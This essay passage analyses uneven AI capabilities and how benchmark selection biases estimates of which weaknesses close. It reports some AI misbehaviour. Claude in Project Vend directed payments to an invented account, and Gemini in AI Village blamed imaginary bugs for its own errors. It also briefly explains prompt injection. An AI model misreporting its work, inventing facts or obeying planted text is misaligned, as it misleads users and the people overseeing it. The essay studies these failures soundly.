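Lists like this go out of date fast. In *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) describes a software engineer who told leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. The article, published in April, adds that many weaknesses identified in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone. It gave ARC-AGI-3 as an example of a test that no leading system could master, but GPT-6 Astra nearly solved it five months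 later with the more helpful harness.

### Crossing lines

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) studied the failure Toner used as her example, counting how often two lines cross, in *Vision language models are blind*. They drew 1,800 images, each with two coloured lines that bent once, and asked four leading models whether the lines crossed zero, one or two times. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o was right 42 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, 75 per cent. The models made more errors when the lines ran close together. The same Claude model scored about 91 per cent on a well-known set of questions about charts, so it could evidently follow the general course of a line without seeing exactly where it went.

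Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. Models of this kind have an encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write the answer. In two small open models, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output counted the crossings correctly over 99 per cent of the time. The encoder had therefore captured the information needed to count the crossings, but the language model couldn't use it. Outsiders can't run this check on GPT-4o, so its errors may have a different cause.

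Early reasoning models did no better than comparable ordinary models across the seven tasks in the set, scoring 71.6 per cent against 72.8 per cent. The human baseline of 100 per cent is an assumption, but a safe one for a task this simple.

### Clock faces and picture problems

The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes ClockBench, Alek Safar's set of 180 clocks in 36 designs, with four questions about each clock. Five people got 89.1 per cent right, while the best of 11 models got 13.3 per cent.

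Alibaba's Qwen3-VL leads a later leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which includes models up to Gemini 3 Pro, with 39.4 per cent. GPT-4o is near the bottom with 5 per cent. Oddly, the reasoning versions do badly. Qwen3-VL's reasoning version scored 14.4 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 32.8 per cent in its chat version but 11.1 per cent at its high reasoning setting. ClockBench suggests that the task may require reasoning about the picture itself, whereas the models reason in text. If a model's first description of the dial misplaces the hour hand, thinking longer about that description won't correct the error.

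The hour hand seems to be the main difficulty for models reading clocks. The blogger synthsentience, in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, found that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels and did far worse when it stopped short, as hour hands do. Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) fit this. On clean images of clocks, 41 per cent of its readings were within five minutes of the right time, yet its average error was 63 minutes. The other readings must therefore have been off by more than an hour and a half on average, which is hard to explain by errors in reading the minute hand alone. When the images had both odd viewpoints and odd lighting, the share within five minutes fell to 25 per cent.

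Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best ClockBench score at 50.1 per cent, compared with 90.1 for people. Newer models probably do better, since researchers have started using them to read clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), a study of how image generators draw clocks, had GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude 5.5 model read every dial and a third model settle disagreements, which left only a few dials for its author to decide. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 for the same job because of their ClockBench results, but didn't trust them alone and added a specialised clock-reading network and three human readers. Their estimate of how often one image generator drew the right time ranged from 63 to 78 per cent, depending on the method of reading. Some of that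 spread arises because the readers saw different numbers of images, but it is still wider than one would expect if they all read clocks competently.

On picture problems from the Kangaroo, an international multiple-choice contest, the gap has narrowed much further. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that even the better models of the time, such as Gemini 2.0, struggled when a problem required both looking and step-by-step reasoning. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 answered 94.9 per cent of 168 problems from the 2025 contest for middle-school pupils, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 72.3. The paper still counts visual reasoning as a weakness, because these problems are far easier for people than the AIME and models make avoidable mistakes by turning pictures into words first. That is fair as a description of the models' relative strengths,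 but few middle-school pupils get 95 per cent in such a contest, so GPT-5.5 has closed the gap on this one test by the usual human standard. The problems had been public for a year when the models were tested, so fresh ones might give a lower score.

Pictures that require a chain of physical reasoning remain harder. In the first of four conditions in *DominoBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol had the best exact score, 58 per cent on 38 items. Two models that also tried the items as text did no better, which suggests that difficulty perceiving the images isn't the main problem.

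### Saying false things with confidence

Language models state falsehoods in the same tone as facts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which models asked to rate their confidence mostly gave 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, the first models tested had calibration errors above 70 per cent. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that gives its confidence as 90 per cent but is right 10 per cent of the time is off by 80 points. Questions this hard make overconfidence look worse than it is in everyday use, but models are overconfident there too.

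Scoring rules help to explain this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and subtracts c points for a wrong answer. A model whose guess has a probability p of being right gains by guessing whenever

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

Most tests deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right raises the expected score. If a right answer earned one point, a blank earned none and a wrong answer lost three, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75 per cent confidence. Margondai and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that current training and testing reward confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. Margondai and colleagues also cite other theoretical work, which implies that a language model with accurate probabilities must still make up some rare facts, although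 a model can avoid this if it is able to decline to answer or look the fact up.

If the scoring rule is a large part of the cause, better scoring should produce fast improvement. The BrokenArXiv results are at least compatible with that, since scores nearly doubled in the month between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Mathematics is a favourable case because a developer can produce false theorems in bulk and know that they are false, while a made-up detail in someone's biography is much harder to catch.

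### Running a shop

Anthropic's Project Vend put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's office, basically a fridge with a payment terminal. Claude decided what to stock, set the prices and discussed orders with the staff. Toner thinks it remarkable that this worked at all, but it also went wrong in strange ways. When someone offered $100 for a set of drinks that cost $15, Claude said it would consider the offer. It sometimes told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, it enthusiastically stocked metal objects and sold them at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It once told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

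These failures are of different kinds. The invented account is another case of the false-claims problem, this time involving money. Selling below cost is a failure to check something easily checked. Only the blazer episode is clearly a loss of coherence, in which a model loses track of the facts of its own situation as a job goes on.

Vending-Bench studies this last failure in a deliberately simple simulated business. According to Margondai and colleagues, every model in the original 2025 tests had some runs that collapsed into loops and never recovered. Results varied widely between runs of the same model. The collapses weren't clearly related to the limit on how much text the model could take in, so running out of memory alone doesn't explain them.

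Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, give a smaller example that is easier to analyse. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for a web page for practising three chess endings, each a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but most failures involved impossible positions, such as one where it was White's turn although Black was already in check. Claude had loaded a chess library that could have detected that error, but didn't use it to do so. Mineault and colleagues attribute this to weak metacognition, the monitoring of one's own work. They expect that later models may get this task right.

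### How long a task, and how often

METR measures reliability on long programming tasks by publishing a time horizon for an 80 per cent success rate alongside the usual one for 50 per cent. Comparing the two gives some indication of how models fail.

Suppose a model runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

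where λ is the risk per minute. The 50 per cent horizon is ln 2 / λ and the 80 per cent horizon is ln 1.25 / λ, so the second is always 0.32 times the first. Mineault and colleagues find about this ratio for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, it has stayed close to 0.2, and for people it is about 0.04.

Mineault and colleagues consider a lower ratio better, because success rates then fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Someone who can do one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time would manage three-hour tasks half the time at a ratio of 0.32, five-hour tasks at 0.2 and 25-hour tasks at 0.04. They take the gap in this ratio between models and people as evidence that people notice and fix their errors in a way that models still don't.

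That inference is uncertain because a varied set of tasks also lowers the ratio. If half the tasks carry ten times the risk per hour of the other half, the ratio is about 0.24, even though no task gets safer as the work goes on. This may also be part of the reason the ratio for people is low.

Although the ratio has stayed constant, models have become far more reliable on tasks of any fixed length. The 50 per cent horizon rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos, though the Mythos figure is rough because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At a ratio of 0.2, the 80 per cent horizon rose from under a minute to about three hours. Bengio and colleagues report that agents could reliably do some half-hour programming tasks by early 2026, compared with tasks of under ten minutes a year before. But a user who wants a model to succeed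 four times in five must still limit it to jobs a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

Even an 80 per cent success rate is poor for work that nobody checks. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 99 per cent horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50 per cent horizon, or 14 minutes for Mythos. A ratio of 0.2 between the 80 and 50 per cent horizons suggests it is even shorter. These figures extrapolate far beyond the range METR measures, but they explain how a model can complete some two-day projects and still need supervision on short tasks.

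### Computers and hostile text

Agents that operate a computer look at the screen, click and type. AI Village is a public project that gives leading models computers and a shared goal, which in one season was to sell merchandise online. Gemini sold some and then wrote a blog post about the technical bugs that had hindered it, such as a "publish" button that didn't respond. As Toner recounts, an editor's note added that nearly all of these bugs were imaginary. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place. It had misread the screen and then treated its own error as a software bug, which made the error much harder to correct.

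Margondai and colleagues report that the best agents completed about 30 per cent of the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where the work involves browsing, programming and messaging colleagues. This figure is old by the field's standards. They add that the human lead on OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work, has been shrinking, and in September 2026 OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed a new record for computer and browser use. A company's announcement about its own product is weak evidence of how far the gap has closed, but there is little reason to doubt that it has narrowed.

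Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing whether partial credit counts. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps in every task scores 90 per cent with partial credit and zero if only finished tasks count.

Agents that read web pages and emails also face prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model mistakes for instructions. Toner said in October 2025 that models were getting somewhat harder to trick, but that tricking them was still quite possible and was already slowing the broad use of agents. Closing this gap is hard to define because attackers adapt to each defence and can keep trying. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success has a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 300 attempts, so a model that resists 99 per cent of attacks may still be unsafe to give unsupervised access to a bank account.

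### Learning on the job and working with hands

A deployed model doesn't learn from its mistakes the way a new employee usually does, because its parameters stay fixed between releases. Anything it learns from a customer has to go into notes that the harness feeds back to it. Updating the parameters as it works is possible, but Margondai and colleagues point out that models trained on one task after another tend to lose earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

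Mineault and colleagues also mention how much practice models need. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The researchers place lifelong learning among the abilities that AI research has rarely explored.

Models can learn within one session. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them, and did so in fewer moves than most people. The weakness is in carrying forward the lessons of thousands of sessions, and good notes may be enough for many jobs.

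The widest measured gap between AI and people is in household work. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford HAI's finding that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks, which people do routinely.

### Where each weakness stands

In the table of scores, a dash means no comparable figure exists for that year. The 2024 column includes 2024 models that researchers tested later.

| Weak spot | Test | Human baseline | 2024 | 2025 | Latest in 2026 | Status |
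|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing lines | line task by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues | 100% (assumed) | 75% | – | – | unclear |
| Clock faces | ClockBench | 89–91% | 5% (GPT-4o) | 13%, later 39% | 50% | shrinking |
| Picture problems | Kangaroo 2025 | – | – | – | 95% | closed on this test |
| False claims | BrokenArXiv | – | – | – | 72% | shrinking |
| Coherence over long runs | Vending-Bench | – | – | every model had collapses | – | probably shrinking |
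| Operating a computer | TheAgentCompany, tasks completed | 100% (assumed) | – | about 30% | – | shrinking |
| Reliability on long tasks | programming tasks done reliably | – | under 10 minutes | about 30 minutes | about 3 hours (estimate) | shrinking |
| Gap between 80% and 50% horizons | METR, ratio | 0.04 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | little changed |
| Hostile text | no agreed test | – | – | – | – | improving slowly as of 2025 |
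| Learning after deployment | no agreed test | – | – | – | – | little changed |
| Household tasks | robots in real homes | 100% (assumed) | – | – | 12% | wide open |

Since the first wave, models have closed the weaknesses on ARC-AGI-3 and, with the reservation about fresh variants, on the Kangaroo problems. They are also improving at reading clocks, handling false theorems, using computers and completing longer tasks reliably. The verdict on coherence is based on these longer tasks, because a model that regularly lost track of what it was doing could hardly finish tasks of many hours.

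Models' ability to learn after deployment has changed little. A single score for household robots can't show a trend, but at 12 per cent it is very low. Scores from 2024 aren't enough to show that line crossing is still a weakness, especially now that the best models solve nearly all of a picture-based mathematics exam.

### Five conditions

In her talk, Toner gives four reasons for expecting AI to stay uneven. The first is that some work is much easier to check than other work. A proof or a program gives a clear training signal, while it takes years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Her more everyday example is planning a child's summer around overlapping camps, reviews and friends' schedules. This doesn't take great intellect, but it would be awkward to turn into a reward for training.

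The next factor is whether the context a task requires can be given to the model as text. A programming project is nearly ideal because it already consists of text. Toner contrasts it with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to know how to use several clumsy web portals, which guidance is out of date, whom to ask for an exception and how to stay on good terms with them, and much of this has never been written down.

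The third source is whether anyone is trying to make the system fail. An agent on the open web faces opponents, as does any military system, but a scientist using AI for research does not. The last source is physical work. Some materials research suits existing robots, which can mix a compound and measure its properties. But Toner's husband is a chemist whose experiments involve building a part, finding that it doesn't quite work and building another. She doubts that an AI system without such experience could give good advice, even by video call.

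A fifth condition, which overlaps with the others, is that attempts can be repeated easily and with little harm. The training method behind reasoning models and voting or selection at answer time both need many attempts at each problem. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this condition in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, where Narayanan distinguishes tasks by how hard it is to collect data and how serious errors are. He thinks this explains why AI tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop, since a bad draft wastes a few minutes while a wrong purchase costs money.

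Cotra asked whether an agent that checked everything three times, slowly and at great expense, would change his mind. He said it would, but that he had seen no evidence that more computation alone could make agents reliable. The large drop in cost per success since then is some evidence against his view, at least in programming. It is weaker evidence about purchases, because an agent can rerun a test many times but can't undo buying a plane ticket.

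In the next table, "yes" always means that the condition favours AI.

| Task | Easy to check | Fits in text | No opponent | No physical work | Cheap attempts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | yes; proofs less so | yes | yes | yes | yes | closed |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | closed against typical testers |
| ARC-AGI-3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | closed with the helpful harness |
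| Kangaroo picture problems | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | closed on this test |
| Crossing lines | yes | poorly | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Clock faces | yes | poorly | yes | yes | yes | shrinking |
| False factual claims | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | shrinking |
| Long programming tasks | mostly | yes | yes | yes | partly | shrinking |
| Simulated business | yes | yes | mostly | yes | partly | probably shrinking |
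| Operating a computer | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | shrinking |
| Hostile text | partly | yes | no | yes | partly | improving slowly |
| Learning after deployment | no | no | mostly | yes | no | little changed |
| Household tasks | partly | no | yes | no | no | wide open |

Every weak spot with five favourable conditions has closed, and the tasks with the fewest have improved least. The relationship between conditions and progress is much looser in the middle, and several of the entries are judgments that another person might reasonably change.

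### Cases that don't fit so easily

By Toner's criteria, the weakness on ARC-AGI-3 should have closed quickly, and it did. The benchmark is interactive, but none of her five conditions concerns interaction. Its games are small programs that signal when a level has been won. Their grids convert to text without loss, and a developer who builds similar games can let a model play them millions of times. Toner gave her list five months before ARC-AGI-3 came out, so she couldn't have fitted it to the result.

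A kitchen robot also interacts with its surroundings, but it can't drop ten thousand glasses in an afternoon to learn how to hold one. Simulation helps to the extent that simulated glass behaves like real glass.

The image tasks are harder to explain. A program can draw any number of clocks or crossing lines and record the right answer to each. No one is trying to deceive the model, and each attempt takes very little compute. By most of the five conditions, models should have learned to read clocks before they learned to write Olympiad proofs.

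The second condition could rescue the explanation. A picture of a clock is easy to give to a model but hard to put into words, and reasoning models reason in words. The results for crossing lines support this, since the answer was present in the encoder but the language model couldn't access it. The ClockBench scores, which fell with more reasoning, support it too. But this reading stretches Toner's point, which was about unwritten knowledge in a workplace.

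Another, simpler explanation is that hardly anyone tried until recently. The specialised network that Güzelant and colleagues used to read clocks is a small, old-fashioned image classifier trained largely on synthetic clocks. In their own work on drawing clocks, standard image generators put both hands in the right place less than 1 per cent of the time, and a modest amount of training on clocks whose exact times were known raised this to between 63 and 78 per cent. Clock reading was evidently within reach of existing methods, but mathematics and programming were worth more to the companies choosing what to train on.

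False theorems are a similar case. If models did badly on them because developers had rarely included such exercises in training, an outsider could not have learned that from the five conditions.

So the conditions seem to describe what makes a weakness easy to close once a developer works on it. They don't predict when a developer will, so a weakness can outlast a harder one by years simply because nobody worked on it. Simulated businesses are a further complication because, although a bank balance is an excellent checker, one attempt can take a model thousands of steps, and the reward comes only at the end. Longer tasks mean fewer attempts for the same money, which may be why reliability over long runs has improved steadily, without a jump like the one in late 2024.

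The explanation would be seriously weakened if AI quickly became good at a task with unfavourable conditions without training data for that task. Cotra worries that models might learn so much from games, code and simulated environments that they could do messy real-world work with little further practice. Narayanan agrees that such transfer would count heavily against his view that the outside world limits the speed of progress. In the Witness results, most of Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over to another set of games, which suggests that transfer was still limited in mid-2026. A household robot that learned mainly in simulation and then coped with strangers' kitchens would be much stronger evidence that skills can transfer.

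## Selection effects in reasoning from closed gaps to unmeasured ones

The first gaps to close were on tasks where a program could check the answers, which helped researchers measure performance and developers train models. Weaknesses that are hard to score are rarely recorded and are also harder to fix through training. The closed gaps are therefore a biased sample, and the rate at which measured weaknesses have disappeared probably overstates the rate for unmeasured ones.

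### Why measurable gaps are also trainable

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues, much as Toner does, that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to verify. Verification is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, and the check closely tracks quality. It also helps if the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. According to Wei, nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and a benchmark without them would struggle to catch on.

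He supports his rule by pointing out that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. This is good evidence that developers tend to succeed at tasks they can verify, but much weaker evidence that they fail at other tasks, because by his own account few of those become benchmarks.

To see what AI companies leave out of their tests, Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5.2 judge which mental abilities each one required. Most required only abilities on which AI has made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires adapting to unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, a customer-support test that requires some grasp of what the customer is thinking.

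This finding is partly circular, because the scheme defines its top tier as abilities that AI research has rarely explored, and researchers seldom build benchmarks for things they rarely explore. The omission is still large, since the tier includes social reasoning and emotional intelligence, which matter in most jobs. The best models have since overtaken typical human testers on ARC-AGI-2, so at least one gap from this tier closed once a test for it existed.

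Even within mathematics, the easiest tests to grade give a partial view. *Beyond Benchmarks* says that benchmarks often end up testing whatever is easiest to mark, and notes that its own tests leave out proposing conjectures, explaining ideas clearly and working with a person over several exchanges. The measured gap between two models also depends on the kind of test. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 16 points below GPT-5.5 on competitions that check only final answers and 14 points below on research questions with a definite answer. The gap was 37.5 points on the USAMO proofs and 57.5 points on BrokenArXiv's false theorems.

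### An invented example

In this invented example, AI has 100 weak spots, 30 of which a program could check. Developers close 24 of these 30, but only 7 of the other 70. Researchers have built benchmarks for 27 of the checkable weak spots and 7 of the rest. If, within each group, having a benchmark doesn't affect whether a weak spot closes, the expected results are as follows.

| | Checkable | Not checkable | All |
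|---|---|---|---|
| Weak spots | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Number that close | 24 (80%) | 7 (10%) | 31 (31%) |
| Weak spots with a benchmark | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Number of these that close | 21.6 | 0.7 | 22.3 (66%) |
| Weak spots without a benchmark | 3 | 63 | 66 |
| Number of these that close | 2.4 | 6.3 | 8.7 (13%) |

Someone who looked only at benchmarks would conclude that about two-thirds of AI's weaknesses close. The true rate is 31 per cent overall and about 13 per cent among unmeasured weaknesses. This discrepancy arises even though nobody has reported a false score or chosen a test dishonestly.

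In general, the rate in the record is

R = (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂) / (b₁ + b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the numbers of checkable and uncheckable weak spots with benchmarks, and c₁ and c₂ are the rates at which the two kinds close. The bias needs both a difference in coverage and a difference in closure rates. If benchmarks covered the same share of each kind, the record would give the true rate of 31 per cent. If both kinds closed equally often, it wouldn't matter which ones had benchmarks.

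The result depends most on c₂, the share of uncheckable weak spots that close, which is also the hardest number to estimate. Suppose that skills learned on checkable tasks transfer well, so that c₂ is 40 per cent instead of 10. The recorded closure rate is then 72 per cent, the true rate is 52 per cent, and the rate among unmeasured weak spots is 42 per cent. The recorded rate barely changes, although the rate among unmeasured weak spots is about three times higher. A high closure rate on benchmarks is therefore compatible with very different rates elsewhere.

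Checkability can also change. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance. Mathematical proofs also became easier to check once developers had trained models to grade them. If researchers found ways to check 20 of the 70 uncheckable weak spots, and 80 per cent of those 20 then closed, the true rate would rise from 31 to 45 per cent.

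The example counts every weak spot once, however much work it affects. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows why this can mislead. He compares an AI system to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, with the longer spans less safe. The average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span they experience is

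0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

With twice as many supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the person still covers 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. If the supports stand at random points, the span a person is on at any moment is, on average, twice as long as the ordinary average.

This is a theoretical model, and users who learn where a system is unreliable can avoid those tasks. But the same reasoning applies to closure rates. If the uncheckable weak spots each affect more work than the checkable ones, closing 31 per cent of all weak spots fixes the problem for less than 31 per cent of the affected work.

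### Biases in the other direction

Researchers also build tests out of current models' failures, which makes AI look weaker than it is. MathArena's Apex, for example, consists of 12 problems that four leading models failed to solve in four attempts each. If every attempt at a problem had a 10 per cent chance of success, all 16 attempts would fail about 19 per cent of the time. The models would score zero on such a problem at first, then average 10 per cent on new attempts without having improved.

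This effect is real but too small to explain how the best score on Apex rose to 80 per cent by spring 2026, or how the best score reached 94 per cent on a companion set of 48 problems, each of which at least one of the original models had failed.

The later ARC tests have the same bias. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists ARC-AGI among visual puzzle sets, describes some of these sets as adversarially built, and cautions that such puzzles may not represent economically valuable work.

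Building tests from tasks that models fail may also make weak spots appear to close faster. The next models are likely to solve a test that is just out of reach for today's models, while a test that looks hopeless attracts little interest. METR considers it plausible that researchers build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress in the following months. If so, this way of choosing tests exaggerates both how weak models are now and how quickly they improve.

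Weaknesses can also close without anyone recording it. In the invented example, this happens to almost nine of the 31 that close. Mineault and colleagues suspected that models might be able to make their chess practice page by the time readers saw the paper, but nobody will know whether they can unless someone runs the test again. Companies also drop tests that have become too easy. OpenAI's launch report for GPT-4 included several tests of basic abilities such as language comprehension, but the launch documents from late 2025 had almost no separate tests of them. A list of weaknesses compiled from the later documents would omit many that had already closed.

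These biases don't simply cancel the first one, because they affect different quantities. Building tests from failures mainly distorts estimates of how many weaknesses AI has and how severe they are. Because some closures go unrecorded, the total number is higher than the record shows, but unmeasured weaknesses can still close at a much lower rate than measured ones.

### Evidence for a common factor

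If a single underlying ability drove performance on every task, training on mathematics would also improve work that nobody tests, so it would matter much less whether a task can be checked.

Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

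Researchers use principal component analysis to look for a common factor in models' scores. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats this for the remaining variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 base models and a set of standard benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation and the first three for about 97 per cent. The first was close to an average of all the scores, the second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

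Ruan and colleagues also used these components to predict results on other tests. They could accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent using only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is better evidence than the correlations alone, because it shows that scores on simple tests can help predict performance on more complex tasks. But the agent tests were benchmarks too, and they caution that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the models and benchmarks included. They cite one earlier study that found a single factor accounting for 85 per cent of the variation and another that needed three factors to account for 82 per cent.

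Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker common factor in newer data, where the first component accounted for about half the variation. The second component was only borderline significant, but models that ranked high on it were good at operating computers and other agentic tasks, and relatively poor at understanding images and at advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the common factor look stronger than it is.

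Correlations can also arise simply because newer models are better at everything. A group of children of different ages would show a strong correlation between height and vocabulary, but a tall eight-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. Suppose two test scores both rise with a model's release date and are otherwise unrelated. If the shared trend has standard deviation T among the models compared, and each score also has independent variation with standard deviation N, the correlation between them is

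r = T² / (T² + N²)

If T is twice N, the correlation is 0.8. Among models released close together, T might be only half of N, which would make the correlation 0.2. Epoch AI acknowledges that comparisons covering many years of models tend to produce higher correlations.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world, unlike a deep one, unmeasured weaknesses would stay open until somebody funded work on them.

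Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. A model that scored well on every benchmark because its developer had trained it separately for each would have many abilities, but that would not make it generally intelligent in this sense.

Researchers can compute a common factor only from tasks that have benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the Epoch Capabilities Index measures a tendency to score well across benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing. If benchmark scores rise together partly because the tasks are easy to check, adding more easily checked benchmarks will strengthen the factor without showing that it extends to tasks that are harder to check.

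A few researchers have scored more open-ended work. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 model variants for as many distinct, coherent ideas as they could produce. They used another model and a text-similarity measure to decide which ideas counted. Scores for general and scientific questions had a substantial correlation of 0.76, but this still leaves about 42 per cent of the variation in one unexplained by the other, even though the two tests have almost the same format. Stronger models were also less consistent from question to question, producing many ideas for some and very few for others.

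Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the scores follow the common factor, although outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data. The results closest to this test are mixed. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, models with excellent scores elsewhere could hardly play it, and GPT-5 read clocks less accurately with more reasoning. But models can also produce new mathematical results well beyond competition problems. The common factor is a good reason to expect some unmeasured weaknesses to close along with measured ones, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that they close at the same rate.

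### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR took a different approach in 2025, comparing how quickly AI was improving in several kinds of work. It used nine existing benchmarks and, separately, data on Tesla's self-driving software. For the benchmarks, it fitted a curve that, leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, has the form

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is how long a task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When only an overall score was available, METR assumed that β was about 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then chose the value of h that reproduced the score. The resulting estimates are rough, and many of the benchmarks had only estimated human times.

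Time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Those for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. With a doubling time of four months, a 50-fold gap takes almost two years to close, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold in a field that doubles every four months.

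The computer-use result is evidence against dividing weaknesses simply into those that close and those that persist, because a model can be far behind at a task and still be improving quickly. METR found no area where exponential progress was clearly slowing down.

But all the data except the self-driving figures came from benchmarks, and METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Self-driving, the one area with data from real use, also improved the slowest. One case proves little, especially one that involves physical work and required a different method, but this is the result we would expect from the selection argument. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't cover.

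In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also says that the main time-horizon tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the job well.

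### How one missing task can reverse a trend

The choice of tasks can also determine whether AI appears to be getting more or less jagged. Morris and colleagues propose an index that compares a model with people on each task. For task i, they calculate

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where x_i is the model's score, and μ_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. They limit z_i to the range from −C to C, for example with C = 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index for N tasks is the standard deviation of these values:

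J = √[(1/N) Σ(z_i − z̄)²]

where z̄ is their mean. A model that was equally far above or below people on every task would have an index of zero.

Two tests illustrate the method. Human contestants averaged 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 13.20 is 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean. On ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's 41 per cent is 1.02 standard deviations below the mean. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between these standardized scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved more on ARC than on the AIME, which lowered the index to 0.91.

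We can add an invented third task on which every model stays two standard deviations below the human average. The last column shows a hypothetical model with perfect scores on both real tests.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect on both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.99 | 2.29 | 2.50 |
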